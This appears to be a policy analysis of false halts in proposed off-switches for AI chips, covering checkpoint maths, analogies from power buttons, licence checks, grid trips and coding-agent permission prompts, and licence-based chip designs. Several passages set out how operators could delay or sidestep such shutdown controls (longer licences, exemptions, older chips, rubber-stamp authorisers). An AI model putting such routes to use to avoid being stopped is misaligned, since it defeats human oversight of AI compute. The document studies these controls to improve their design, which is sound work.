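An operator who saves checkpoints rarely loses a lot of work in each failure, while one who saves them constantly spends too much time saving. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* works out the best compromise from four quantities:

- c is the time that each checkpoint takes away from training.
- t is the time between checkpoints.
- g is the number of chips.
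- λ is the failure rate of one chip.

Saving takes up a fraction c/t of the time. The run fails gλ times an hour, and each failure destroys on average half the work of one interval, t/2. The total share of time lost is therefore

c/t + gλt/2.

As t grows, the share of time spent saving falls and the share spent on work that is then lost rises. Their total is lowest when the two are equal, at t = √(2c/gλ), where it is √(2cgλ). With four times as many chips, the operator should save twice as often and will lose twice as large a share of the time.

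Epoch AI estimates that a checkpoint took about 2.5 seconds in Llama 3's training run and that each chip failed about once in 50,000 hours. Based on those estimates, the best interval between checkpoints was about four minutes, at which the run would lose 2.1 percent of its time. With 100,000 such chips, a failure would occur about every half-hour, the best interval would be about 1.6 minutes, and the run would lose about 5 percent of its time.

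Operators don't always follow the formula. During the main part of its run, Lablup saved a checkpoint every 134 minutes, although the best interval was about 45. As a result, it lost 2.2 percent of its time instead of 1.3 percent. It later shortened the interval for another stage of training, which brought the lost time within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum.

### When restarting costs more than saving

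Epoch AI's formula leaves out the time needed to restart. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, use a version that includes it. If F is the running time between failures, s the time to save a checkpoint and R the restart time, the best interval is

t = s + √(s² + 2s(F + R)),

and the effective training time is F(1 − s/t) / (F + t/2 + R). For the example of 100,000 chips, with a failure after every 30 minutes of running and 2.5-second checkpoints, this gives:

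| Restart time | Best checkpoint interval | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 minutes | 95% |
| 3 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 86% |
| 10 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 72% |
| 1 hour | 2.8 minutes | 32% |

Faster checkpoints would help very little here. Even if saving took no time, a ten-minute restart after every 30 minutes of running would leave only 75 percent of the time for training. Reflection's engineers found that how often interruptions occurred depended more on the cluster than on their software, so they concentrated on reducing the time lost to each one.

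Epoch AI concludes that hardware failures won't limit the size of training runs, and calculates that the checkpoint method used for Llama 3 would work up to about 70 million chips. Lee and colleagues are less optimistic because they expect restarts to take longer as clusters grow. They project that a run on 600,000 chips might fail every five minutes and need more than an hour for each full restart, leaving almost no time to train. Both could be right if companies adopt methods like Meta's, which keep most of a run going when a chip fails. These methods would also reduce the training time lost to a false halt of a single chip.

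### False halts of the whole fleet

Suppose an off-switch wrongly stops all 100,000 chips for an hour once a month. The operator loses one hour in 720, or 0.14 percent of the month, plus the usual losses from a restart. A three-day halt loses 10 percent of the month. The table converts these losses into money at $3 per chip-hour, an illustrative round number.

| One false halt a month | Share of the month | Value of the lost chip time |
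|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.14% | $300,000 |
| 1 day | 3.3% | $7.2 million |
| 3 days | 10% | $21.6 million |

If each restart takes ten minutes, the same run already loses about 200 hours a month to ordinary failures and checkpoints. Its operator would barely notice an interruption of one more hour, but a three-day interruption would increase the month's losses by more than a third.

An operator can also use a short stop to make pending changes. ByteDance's engineers hold back non-urgent software changes until the next failure, or for up to 24 hours, so that one restart can both recover the run and apply the changes. They could also apply them during a false halt, though too few would be waiting at any time to fill three days.

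How long a halt lasts depends largely on who can end it. After a hardware failure, the operator can restart as soon as the machines are ready, often without anyone intervening. In a later stage of Reflection's training, software resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures automatically. After a false halt, the operator might have to convince a regulator or a chip maker that the stop was a mistake. If the office that approves restarts were closed for a long weekend, a fault that took an hour to diagnose could stop training for three days. Halving the number of such halts would save less time than allowing the operator to restart within a day.

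A 2.5-second warning would also help, because the operator in the example could save a checkpoint and lose no work. The warning matters less than the length of the halt, since an operator who saves every two minutes would lose only a minute of work on average without it.

### False halts of single chips

The frequency of false halts matters much more if the chips halt separately. Suppose each chip's off-switch causes one false halt in ten years, the same rate as the single sensor in the earlier example. A fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 27 false halts a day, and in an ordinary synchronised run each one would stop every chip. False halts and hardware failures together would interrupt the run every 19 minutes, compared with every 30 for hardware failures alone. With ten-minute restarts, effective training time would fall from 72 to about 62 percent.

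To keep false halts from increasing the number of interruptions by more than 1 percent, the designer would have to limit them to about one per chip every 570 years. If the same fault stopped every chip at once, one such halt in ten years would add only one interruption. 100,000 independent faults would therefore do more damage than one shared fault, provided the shared one didn't last long, even though reliability engineers normally worry about failures with a common cause.

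The length of a halt hardly matters when it affects only one chip, because the operator can replace the machine with a spare and restart. ByteDance's engineers calculated that a job on 1,024 machines needed only four spares to cover 99 percent of cases. Spares don't help when a fault stops the whole fleet, and they would run out if many chips stayed off for long.

### False alarms that operators control

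Operators already deal with false alarms from their own systems. The software that connects the chips waits a set time for a chip to respond before treating it as failed. If the wait is too short, one slow chip will cause a healthy run to restart. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *FFTrainer* that a widely used Nvidia library waits ten minutes by default to avoid unnecessary restarts. Wan and colleagues mention waits of 30 or 60 minutes when a job hangs without an error message.

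Long timeouts waste more time on large fleets, where failures are more frequent. If a run fails after every three hours of work and the software waits ten minutes each time, about 5 percent of the total time is lost to waiting. If it fails after every half-hour of work, a quarter is lost. These are upper limits, because most failures produce an error message that software can detect in about a minute.

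Meta's engineers therefore used a 60-second timeout in their test, long enough for about three training steps. ByteDance added separate checks that can detect a dead network card in 30 seconds. For network switches, which sometimes recover without help, its system raises an alert only after two failed checks in a row. Like voting between sensors, this reduces false alarms without making the operator wait ten minutes for every real failure.

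ByteDance also deliberately accepts some false alarms. When its system can't identify which machine is at fault, it may remove a group of eight, although usually only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues call this acceptable because restarting the whole run quickly matters more than temporarily losing six or seven healthy machines.

These engineers control the timeouts, the spares and the restart, so they can tolerate false alarms or reduce them. They have no reason to defeat a detector they can adjust. An off-switch under someone else's control would give them fewer options, and its designer would also have to consider their timeouts. If a faulty off-switch paused every chip for two minutes without erasing its memory, a run with a ten-minute timeout might continue afterwards, but with a 60-second timeout the software could treat the pause as a failure and restart everything.

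### Services that can't make up lost time

A training run that stops for an hour finishes about an hour late. But when a model that answers customers' questions stops, the company can't go back and serve the people who gave up waiting.

Single-chip halts would probably matter less to such a service than to a training run. Reflection's later training stage used about 80 percent of its resources to generate answers from the model, much as a service for customers would. When some of the chips generating answers failed, the operator could usually replace the affected group of chips while the other groups kept working. Only the interrupted answers had to start again from the beginning.

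Halting the whole fleet could cost far more. A company that earned $20 billion a year from its services would take in about $2.3 million an hour, nearly eight times the value of the idle chips in the example. It wouldn't lose all of that in a one-hour halt, since some customers would come back later and subscribers would already have paid. After three days, though, many business customers might have moved to a competitor. Operators of customer services therefore have more reason than operators of training runs to object to a fleet-wide halt, even a short one.

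### Lost time in a race

Companies that train the most advanced models also compete to release them first. If a false halt delays one company by three days, it could lose sales or prestige worth more to it than the $21.6 million of chip time. A fault that stopped every competitor for the same three days would waste as much computing but leave their relative positions unchanged. An operator may therefore object more to an off-switch that only its own chips carry than to one that its competitors' chips carry too.

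AI companies can tolerate some delays despite competition. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The postponement is at least 14 times as long as the three-day halt in the example.

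The postponement probably harmed Anthropic much less than a false halt of the same length would have, because the company could plan for it and keep using its chips. Smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic also believed it was gaining better security and alignment from the delay. A false halt would bring an operator no benefit and would leave its chips idle until somebody else agreed to a restart.

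## Emergency stops, licence checks and permission prompts in computing

When faulty hardware interrupts a training run, the operator decides how to repair the hardware and when to restart. Computing companies have less control over other stops, such as those caused by power-off buttons, software licences and the grid operator's right to disconnect them. Their responses to these stops are some of the closest evidence of what an AI compute operator would do with an off-switch.

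### The red button by the door

In 1959 a fire in the Air Force's statistical division at the Pentagon caused $6.9 million of damage and destroyed three IBM computers. It began with magnetic tape stored too close to a light bulb, according to IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of failure* (2017). Three years later the National Fire Protection Association published its first standard for protecting computers, according to TechTarget's *emergency power off (EPO) button*. The emergency power-off button came from IBM's recommendation to the association. Donelan (2007) writes in *History of the EPO (Emergency Power Off)* that the button was originally meant to protect property, not lives.

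The emergency power-off button is often large and red and sits near the exit, where firefighters can reach it. Many computer rooms also have a button that unlocks the door, and people sometimes press the wrong one. TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* also mentions sabotage and quotes a consultant, Ken Brill, who called the result "a corporate heart attack". Nobody seems to have published a count of accidental presses, but one press can stop every machine in the room, so an owner might object to even one accident in 20 years.

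Most American data centres need an emergency power-off button only if they use certain kinds of wiring, such as loose power cables under a raised floor that carries cooling air. EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* describes the button as a condition of these more flexible wiring rules, because the wiring adds to the risk of fire. An owner can avoid the button by paying for ordinary wiring. Suppose that costs an extra $500,000 and an accidental press would cost $5 million. Leaving aside the button's value in a fire, the owner should choose ordinary wiring if he puts the chance of an accidental press over the building's life above 10 percent.

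Some owners wanted the flexible wiring without the risk. Starting in 2007, a group from Brill's Uptime Institute and AFCOM, an association of data centre managers, researched the button's history and travelled around the country to persuade the panels that write the electrical code. Their proposal passed the final stage for objections in June 2010 and went into the 2011 code. Since then, the code has let owners put the button outside the computer room, and it also has an exception for "critical operations data systems".

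Many older buttons remain. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* describes a server room with a button at each exit, under a cover that prevents accidental shutdowns. Lifting the cover takes a moment in a fire, but this reduces protection much less than having no button would.

### Licences that expire

On 12 August 2008, customers of the software company VMware could not start their virtual machines. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer, and one server can run many of them. According to VMware's *Unable to Power On virtual machine*, the company had accidentally left a time limit in a recent update, so servers with that update treated valid licences as expired.

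*Apparent Date/Time Issue With Update 2* (Lowe, 2008) explained that virtual machines already running should have been safe. However, customers couldn't start others or move running ones between servers. In HSE's terms, the licence check was an interlock and not a trip, because it blocked starts but didn't interrupt work in progress. A company with nothing to start that day lost nothing, but if a machine crashed, its owner couldn't restart it on the same server or on a spare with the same update.

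Users were sharing a temporary workaround while it was still 11 August in the United States and already 12 August in Asia. VMware promised corrected software within 36 hours, according to ntpro.nl (2008), and then apologised for a delay. To install it, customers had to move a server's virtual machines elsewhere or shut them down, and some had no corrected server to move them to. ntpro.nl reports that VMware looked for a way to avoid this but found none that worked consistently. VMware continued to sell licences after correcting the mistake.

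Nvidia gives its customers more time. Its software lets virtual machines share a graphics processor, and each machine needs a licence. Under the current rules in Nvidia's *Licensing*, a machine that starts without one runs at full speed for 20 minutes, after which its computing speed drops to an idle level. A licensed machine that loses contact with the licence server also gets a grace period. In both cases, full speed returns as soon as the machine has a valid licence. Nvidia says that with an older version, an unlicensed machine slowed down after 20 minutes and lost its computing functions after 24 hours.

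Licence checks can go wrong even for paying customers. Nvidia's list of known issues includes machines that fail to obtain a licence, in one case after an ordinary software upgrade, and a control panel that may show a licensed machine as unlicensed. We don't know how often such faults slow anyone down or how customers have reacted.

The grace period prevents a false halt whenever a network fault ends before the grace period runs out. Derating helps less, at least for a large training run, because a chip at idle speed would delay the others almost as much as a stopped one. The automatic return to full speed is more valuable, since the customer doesn't have to persuade anyone that the stop was a mistake.

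### Data centres that leave the grid too soon

Data centres have protective systems that switch them to batteries or generators when the grid's voltage drops. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, for at most 66 milliseconds each time. Data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched themselves to backup power, according to the *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

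Most of the large loads disconnected from the grid because their control systems were set to switch to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute. They then stayed on backup power until someone reconnected them by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this "3 strikes you're out". The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. By then, the voltage had been low for a total of about a sixth of a second. About 1,260 megawatts of load then left the grid and didn't return for hours.

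This setting makes sense for the owner. The computers keep running, so a false trip uses only some fuel and staff time, whereas a missed power failure could crash the whole site. If a switch to backup power cost $10,000 and a crash $1 million, switching would save money as long as more than one alarm in 100 was real. But switching leaves the grid's operators with power stations producing more than their customers are using, which raises voltage and frequency.

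The rises in 2024 were harmless, but the disconnections have grown. Another 1,500 megawatts disconnected in February 2025. On 22 July 2026 a broken line led nearly 3,000 megawatts of data centres to disconnect, and the resulting jump in voltage caused others to do the same, bringing the total to about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4 percent of the regional grid's load. PJM, which runs that grid, restored the balance within nine minutes. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said of the data centres, "we feel they are disconnecting too early".

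Grid regulators want data centres to make their trips less sensitive, whereas railway and nuclear regulators try to keep owners from weakening theirs. On 9 July 2026 the Texas utility commission voted 5–0 to require large computing sites to stay connected through brief grid disturbances (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). A site that trips anyway may be ordered to disconnect from the grid. The rule covers sites that received approval to start drawing power on or after 15 November 2025.

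A trade group for cryptocurrency miners put the cost of complying at $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, or $150 million to $300 million for a 300-megawatt site. It argued that new power lines and generators might solve the problem instead. Other large customers questioned whether the commission had the authority to make such rules.

A week after the Texas vote, the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to file standards for computing sites by the end of 2026 (FERC, 2026). The drafts cover connection studies, operating data and the coordination of protective equipment (NERC, 2026). They would apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more on high-voltage lines (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). Limits on when a site may disconnect are not due until 2027.

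David Souder, who directs system operations at PJM, called the disconnections "unsustainable" (PJM, 2026). On 16 November the company asked the federal regulator to approve its own rules, which would take effect on 16 January 2027 and give existing sites a year to comply (PJM, 2026). NERC submitted a separate proposal the same month, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). PJM had earlier faced a similar problem with wind and solar plants that disconnected during minor disturbances, and in 2019 it approved voluntary guidelines for them.

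### A switch in the grid operator's hands

Texas also has a law for the opposite situation, in which the grid operator needs data centres to stop drawing power. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires local utilities to arrange a way to cut power to most customers that connect directly to the high-voltage network after that year. The utility must do this before connecting them, and can then cut their power during "firm load shed", when the operator cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid.

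The law limits the disruption in several ways. The utility has to coordinate the cut with the customer as far as it can. In an emergency, once the operator has used almost all available market services, it can tell large sites with enough backup generation either to run their generators, which lets them keep computing, or to reduce their load. A voluntary scheme also pays sites of 75 megawatts or more to reduce their demand, with at least 24 hours' notice.

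A data centre can't avoid these cuts by setting up next to a power station. In the first test case, on 24 July 2026, the Texas commission held that an emergency cut can exceed the capacity of the generator paired with the site, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. A 500-megawatt data centre that shares a site with a 200-megawatt generator, for example, could have to give up more than 200 megawatts.

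To get a grid connection, new data centres in Texas must accept an off-switch that someone else controls. Their owners can expect stops to be rare and the reasons to be obvious. But the mandatory power cuts apply only to sites connected since the start of 2026, so it is too early to tell how owners would respond to several mistaken ones.

### Prompts that users approve by habit

AI coding agents write programs and run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before every command or change to a file. Each request halts the agent until someone answers, which takes a second or two if the developer is watching but may take an hour if they have gone to lunch.

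According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and a quarter of sessions start with the prompts turned off. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a company whose engineers hated the prompts but which considered turning them off too dangerous because of security and legal concerns. People who lose time to prompts may care less about the risk than their employers do.

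Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time. They caught about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. That is little better than the 3 percent they would have caught by rejecting requests at random as often as ordinary users reject them.

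The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. If the result carried over to real use, the prompts would stop 13.6 percent of dangerous commands in three-quarters of sessions and none in the rest, or about 10 percent overall. People do read some requests, however. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, perhaps because a plan gives them a real decision to make.

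*Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes an alternative that Anthropic introduced in March 2026. An automated reviewer checks each action, lets safe ones through and blocks risky ones. If it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August.

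The reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It stopped 800 dangerous commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had missed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, but the gap is too large for a modest bias to reverse. Another solution is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do little harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but laborious, because someone has to configure it for each new task.

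### Why some stops survived

| Stop | How often it is false | What a false stop costs the operator | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-off button | Unknown | Every machine in the room | Owners cover it, move it or build without it |
| VMware's licence check | One widespread fault | Machines that can't start | VMware corrected it |
| Nvidia's licence check | Unknown | Almost all computing speed, after a grace period | Nvidia kept it |
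| Switch to backup power | Three large events in Virginia | Fuel and staff time | Owners kept it, and regulators want it less sensitive |
| Power cuts under Texas law | Too new to tell | Computing time, unless the site has generators | New sites must accept it |
| Permission prompts | Nearly always | Seconds to hours | Many users turned it off, and Anthropic replaced it |

False trips explain fairly well what happened to the prompts. Needless prompts were frequent, a user acting alone could turn prompts off, and on a private computer nobody else would necessarily notice. False trips explain the campaign against the power-off button only when combined with their consequences, because people probably pressed the button by accident much less often than users see a needless prompt. The switch to backup power shows that owners will keep a device that trips falsely if other people bear most of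 the consequences.

The operators' size and visibility also mattered. A data centre owner who removed a required button would be breaking the electrical code in a building that inspectors visit, so owners worked to change the code. Miners and crypto companies in Texas also objected publicly to the new grid rule. None of these cases includes a large operator secretly disabling a legally required stop, but an operator that had done so would be unlikely to disclose it.

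## What proposed AI chip off-switches say about false halts

Researchers have proposed off-switches similar to Nvidia's licence checks. An AI chip would run only while it held a valid operating licence. There are no working prototypes, so nobody has counted their false halts. But the published designs are detailed enough to show where false halts would come from and roughly how rare they would have to be.

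### Thousands of switches on each chip

Petrie published the most detailed design in September 2025. It would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across every AI chip. Each block would do a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would refuse to do it without permission. It works as follows:

1. When the chip powers up, every block has a usage allowance of zero.
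2. Each block generates a random number and sends it out of the chip, probably through the owner, to whoever authorises its use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. If the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work until it receives another licence.

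Petrie chose a dead-man switch because nobody can reliably send a stop command to an offline chip in an unknown location. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of a chip like Nvidia's H100.

The large number of blocks improves security, because anyone who wanted to run the chip without permission would have to defeat most of them. But it also creates more opportunities for a false halt. As in one-out-of-two voting, but with 10,000 sensors instead of two, a single block that wrongly refuses can spoil the whole chip's work. It might not stop the chip cleanly. Petrie notes that if any part of the chip is broken, the overall computation will be faulty, and an operator may take longer to notice wrong results than a stopped chip.

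### The firmware version and the guarantee processor

An earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), described a version that needs no new hardware. It would use the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. The chip would have one allowance, measured in clock cycles. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about six days on a chip that runs at two billion cycles a second.

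A chip with this firmware could store several licences and move on to the next when one ran out. It would lose any unused allowance when switched off, but it could restart with a stored licence without contacting anyone. A chip with the main 2025 design couldn't restart this way, because each licence is tied to a random number that the block generates after the power comes on. This makes licences harder to reuse, but the chip needs a new one from the authoriser after every power cycle.

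The firmware version has a different weakness, because the chip must permanently record each licence it has used and Petrie thinks there may be room for only tens or hundreds of records. If there were room for 100 and the chip had to last five years, each licence would need to last 18 days on average. One variant of the 2025 block has a similar limit of about 2,000 licences. Daily licences for five years would use 1,825 of them, leaving enough for at least 175 power cycles, or about one every ten days. A chip that restarted much more often could use up its licences before the end of its working life.

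Other designs put the controls in a single guarantee processor, which sits in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This processor could wrongly refuse 10,000 times as often as each block in a 10,000-block design and still cause the same number of false halts. But Ansari calls the processor a single point of failure and says nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

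Some of these processors would also permanently disable the chip if they detected an intrusion, so a false detection would destroy a working chip. If a chip costs $30,000 and an hour of its time is worth $3, losing it is equivalent to leaving it idle for about 14 months. Petrie's blocks could also have detectors, but these would only reset the allowance, and a new licence would restart the chip.

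Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale of readiness. Checking a chip's location with software is "near-term", off-switches and guarantee processors still require research and development, and control shared between several parties is "speculative". He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If the work began at the end of 2026, the switches would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie thought the firmware version could be ready within a year.

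### One wrongful refusal in a billion months

A fleet of 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each has a billion blocks. To keep wrongful refusals to one a month across the fleet, each block could wrongly refuse only once every billion months, or about 83 million years.

The blocks are very small, so this is less far-fetched than it sounds. Meta's Llama 3 training run had about one interruption for every 50,000 chip-hours, from all causes. If every interruption came from a failed chip, and failures were proportional to the number of transistors, the blocks would cause half a percent of them and stop a chip somewhere in the fleet every 100 hours, or about seven times a month. This misses the target, but a run on a fleet that size already stops about every half-hour, so its operator would hardly notice. The estimate is rough, and probably too high for worn-out parts, because many of Meta's interruptions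 came from software, the network and other faults outside the chips.

Delivering the licences may be harder. Petrie's calculations assume two licences per block per day, or two billion a day for the fleet. If one attempt in 1,000 failed and blocks did not retry, there would be two million wrongful refusals a day. If each block could make four attempts before its allowance ran out, and each attempt failed independently, there would be only about one wrongful refusal every 16 months.

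The attempts won't be independent if the blocks share a design flaw or the authoriser's computers are down. VMware's expired time limit in 2008 affected every server with the same update, and retrying didn't help. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could prevent legitimate use, and expects the usual methods of checking chip designs to deal with this. He also suggests mixing several types of block on each chip, so that one weakness doesn't unlock them all. But this makes false halts more likely, because a flaw in any one type could stop the chip.

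### How long should a licence last?

An operator can survive an outage at the authoriser if its chips have enough allowance left. Suppose outages happen four times a year and last six hours on average, and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which long outages are progressively rarer. The chance that an outage lasts longer than L hours is then e^(−L/6). If the operator constantly tops up its licences to L hours, the number of false halts a year is

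4 × e^(−L/6).

Under this distribution, an outage that has outlasted the licence will last another six hours on average. The table also shows the value of the lost time for 100,000 chips at $3 an hour each, excluding the cost of restarting.

| Licence kept topped up to | False halts a year | Time lost a year | Value of lost chip time | Delay before a real shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.5 | 8.8 hours | $2.6 million | 6 hours |
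| 24 hours | 0.07 | 26 minutes | $130,000 | 24 hours |
| 72 hours | 0.00002 | Half a second | $44 | 72 hours |

Going from six hours to 24 prevents about 95 percent of the false halts. Going from 24 to 72 prevents nearly all of the remaining 5 percent or so, but someone who wanted to stop the chips would have to wait two more days. Petrie favours licences that last for days, to allow time to restore communications or deliver licences by satellite or on a storage device.

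The figure for 72 hours is unrealistically low. If one outage in 100 lasted more than three days, because of a cyberattack or a long holiday weekend, there would be 0.04 false halts a year, about 1,600 times as many as in the table.

The operator also has to renew early. If it waited until each 24-hour licence ran out, some outages would begin when the licence had only minutes left, and it would have about one false halt a year instead of one in 14 years. In 2024 Petrie suggested that regulators could discourage stockpiling by asking for proof that a chip had used its old licences before they issued more. If applied strictly, this rule would prevent early renewal. A limit on the total allowance would prevent stockpiling and still let operators renew early.

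A real shutdown could take longer than the table indicates, because the allowance is measured in operations rather than hours. A chip running at half speed could make a 24-hour licence last two days.

How much the delay matters depends on why someone wants to stop the chips. A cooperative operator could switch them off after a telephone call, so the licence matters when the operator refuses or nobody knows where the chips are. A three-day delay makes little difference if a stolen chip might otherwise run for years, but it could matter a great deal if an AI system were doing damage every hour.

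### Restarting after a power cut

A long licence doesn't help a chip that has lost power, because the chip's allowance resets to zero. In the example, the authoriser is down for 24 hours a year, or 0.27 percent of the time, so an unrelated power cut would rarely happen while it is down. But a storm could cut the chip's power and take down the authoriser at the same time.

The authoriser also has to cope with the surge in demand after a power cut. Two billion licences a day is about 23,000 a second. The fleet would need a billion at once when power returned, which would take 12 hours at that rate. To issue them within ten minutes, the authoriser would need about 70 times its usual capacity. Otherwise a one-minute power cut could stop the fleet for half a day even if every part of the off-switch worked correctly.

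Ordinary repairs would also get harder during an outage. If a chip failed every half-hour and engineers had to restart its server each time, about 12 servers would be waiting for licences after six hours. The operator could replace them with spares, but only if the spares were already running and licensed.

### When the authoriser makes a mistake

An authoriser can also withhold a licence because it wrongly believes the operator is breaking the rules. The blocks would then be working correctly, so better hardware wouldn't prevent the false halt.

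One way to look for unauthorised training is to monitor a data centre's electricity use, because large training runs draw a lot of power for a long time. But so do climate simulations and other heavy computing. Ansari found no published study of how often this method wrongly flags other work as training, and says regulators need that figure before they can base decisions on the method.

Methods that combine power use with data on network traffic and chip activity have identified training with 95 percent accuracy, at least when the operator wasn't trying to hide it. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 large computing jobs are unauthorised training runs, and that a detector is right 95 percent of the time about both legitimate and unauthorised jobs. It would flag about 10 unauthorised jobs and 50 legitimate ones. An authoriser that withheld licences from every flagged job would wrongly halt five legitimate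 jobs for every unauthorised one it stopped. It would do much better to respond to a flag by questioning the operator.

### Four views of off-switches

Petrie's design is meant to prevent large-scale unauthorised use even by a secret project with $1 billion to spend. If it works, operators' annoyance at false halts matters much less than it did in other industries, because they could not act on it by disabling the switch at scale. A one-day false halt every month would cost the operator of 100,000 chips about $86 million a year in chip time, which is a strong reason to complain but far less than that project's budget. An unlock also could not be shared as a download, as miners did with Nvidia's hash limiter. This is a good argument that operators would not defeat a switch already in the chip, but the leading chip designers would first have to put it there, and they listen to their customers,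 who might object to false halts.

Nvidia opposes kill switches altogether. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that they create single points of failure. The company sells chips to customers who might not want a switch in them, but its objection is serious. However many blocks a chip has, they all depend on the same few signing keys, and if every copy of a key were lost, the chips that needed it would stop permanently. Petrie proposes keeping backup copies in different places and using separate keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys limit the harm only if each training run uses chips from a single batch, because a run that used chips from ten batches would stop if any one of the ten keys were lost.

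The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objects that mandates harm the people who use the chips. The objection is most convincing for operators who obey the law. They would never give the authoriser a reason to stop their chips, so every halt they suffered would be false, and they would also have to pay for the switch and the paperwork. Some users might gain, however. Petrie suggested in 2024 that licensing could let companies sell chips to customers who can't buy them under current export rules.

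The CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, supports a more limited measure that would make exported chips report their location. It says prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100. As Ansari explains, the time a chip takes to exchange messages with servers in known places limits how far from each server it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If network congestion delayed a reply by ten milliseconds, the chip could seem up to 1,500 kilometres further away than it was.

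If the location check only informs an official, an error is a false alarm, and somebody can repeat the measurement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and proposes chips that deactivate or limit themselves in an unauthorised area. A slow network could then cause a false halt, depending on how the chip responded when it couldn't confirm its location. The action fund's position therefore avoids most of the problem, but a location check can't stop a dangerous training run in a data centre at an authorised location.

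### What an operator could still do

An operator that can't defeat the switch can still ask the authoriser for longer licences. After a false halt, a request to go from one day to three would seem reasonable, and so might a later request for thirty. A real shutdown would then take a month, even though nobody had tampered with a chip.

Operators could also ask for exemptions. A data centre with no outside connection would have a good case, because Petrie's blocks have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per chip, and the centre's owner might worry that other data could leak out the same way.

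Operators could also avoid the switch by using older chips that lack it, but probably not for long. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If this continued and all new chips had the switch, the old ones would provide less than 4 percent of that computing power after four years. Chips from manufacturers that never fitted the switch would remain an alternative for longer.

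Operators might also move their work to countries that don't require the switch. Ansari rates remote disabling as politically speculative because he thinks many governments would refuse to give anyone else the power to disable their chips.

Finally, a government could abandon the system without repealing anything. Software would have to sign two billion licences a day, and the government could set it to approve every request. An inspector who examined the chips would still find all the switches intact. Someone would have to test the system to find out whether it still worked, for instance by withholding licences from a few chips and checking that they stopped.

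### Making false halts easier to live with

One remedy is a grace period like the one in Nvidia's licence checks. A 24-hour licence with a 48-hour grace period prevents the same false halts as a 72-hour licence and delays a real shutdown just as long. But the operator knows there is a problem as soon as the grace period begins, and has two days to fix it.

A chip could also slow down instead of shutting off. Ansari describes a proposal in which a chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expires. Like Nvidia's derating, this would do little to help a large training run, though it might give the operator time to save a checkpoint. Dropping only to half speed would be much less disruptive for a company that serves customers, but it could also let a dangerous AI system keep running.

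Having several authorisers protects against an outage at one of them, as long as they don't all have to sign. The table assumes each is unavailable for 24 hours a year and that their outages are independent.

| Signatures required | Time a year without licences | Authorisers who must refuse to stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| The only authoriser's | 24 hours | One |
| Both of two | 48 hours | One |
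| Any two of three | 12 minutes | Two |

As with two-out-of-three voting between sensors, no single authoriser can stop the chips by mistake or keep them running against the wishes of the other two. Some proposals would instead require every participating government to sign, which gives each a veto but makes false halts more common. Ansari says nobody has settled what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

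A chip could also have an emergency pass that the operator could use once without permission. Using it would leave a record, much as plants log their bypasses. With a 24-hour licence and a 24-hour pass, the example would have one false halt in about 750 years. An operator could misuse the pass to delay a real shutdown by a day, but the record would be evidence of the misuse.

Compensation wouldn't directly prevent false halts, but it wouldn't delay a real shutdown. An authoriser that paid for lost chip time would owe the operator about $130,000 a year on average with 24-hour licences and $2.6 million with six-hour ones. That would give the authoriser a reason to keep its own computers running, but it might also make the authoriser hesitate to halt a fleet when the evidence was uncertain. INPO's president worried that reactor operators would similarly hesitate when regulators counted manual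 scrams against them.

### Bills in the US Congress

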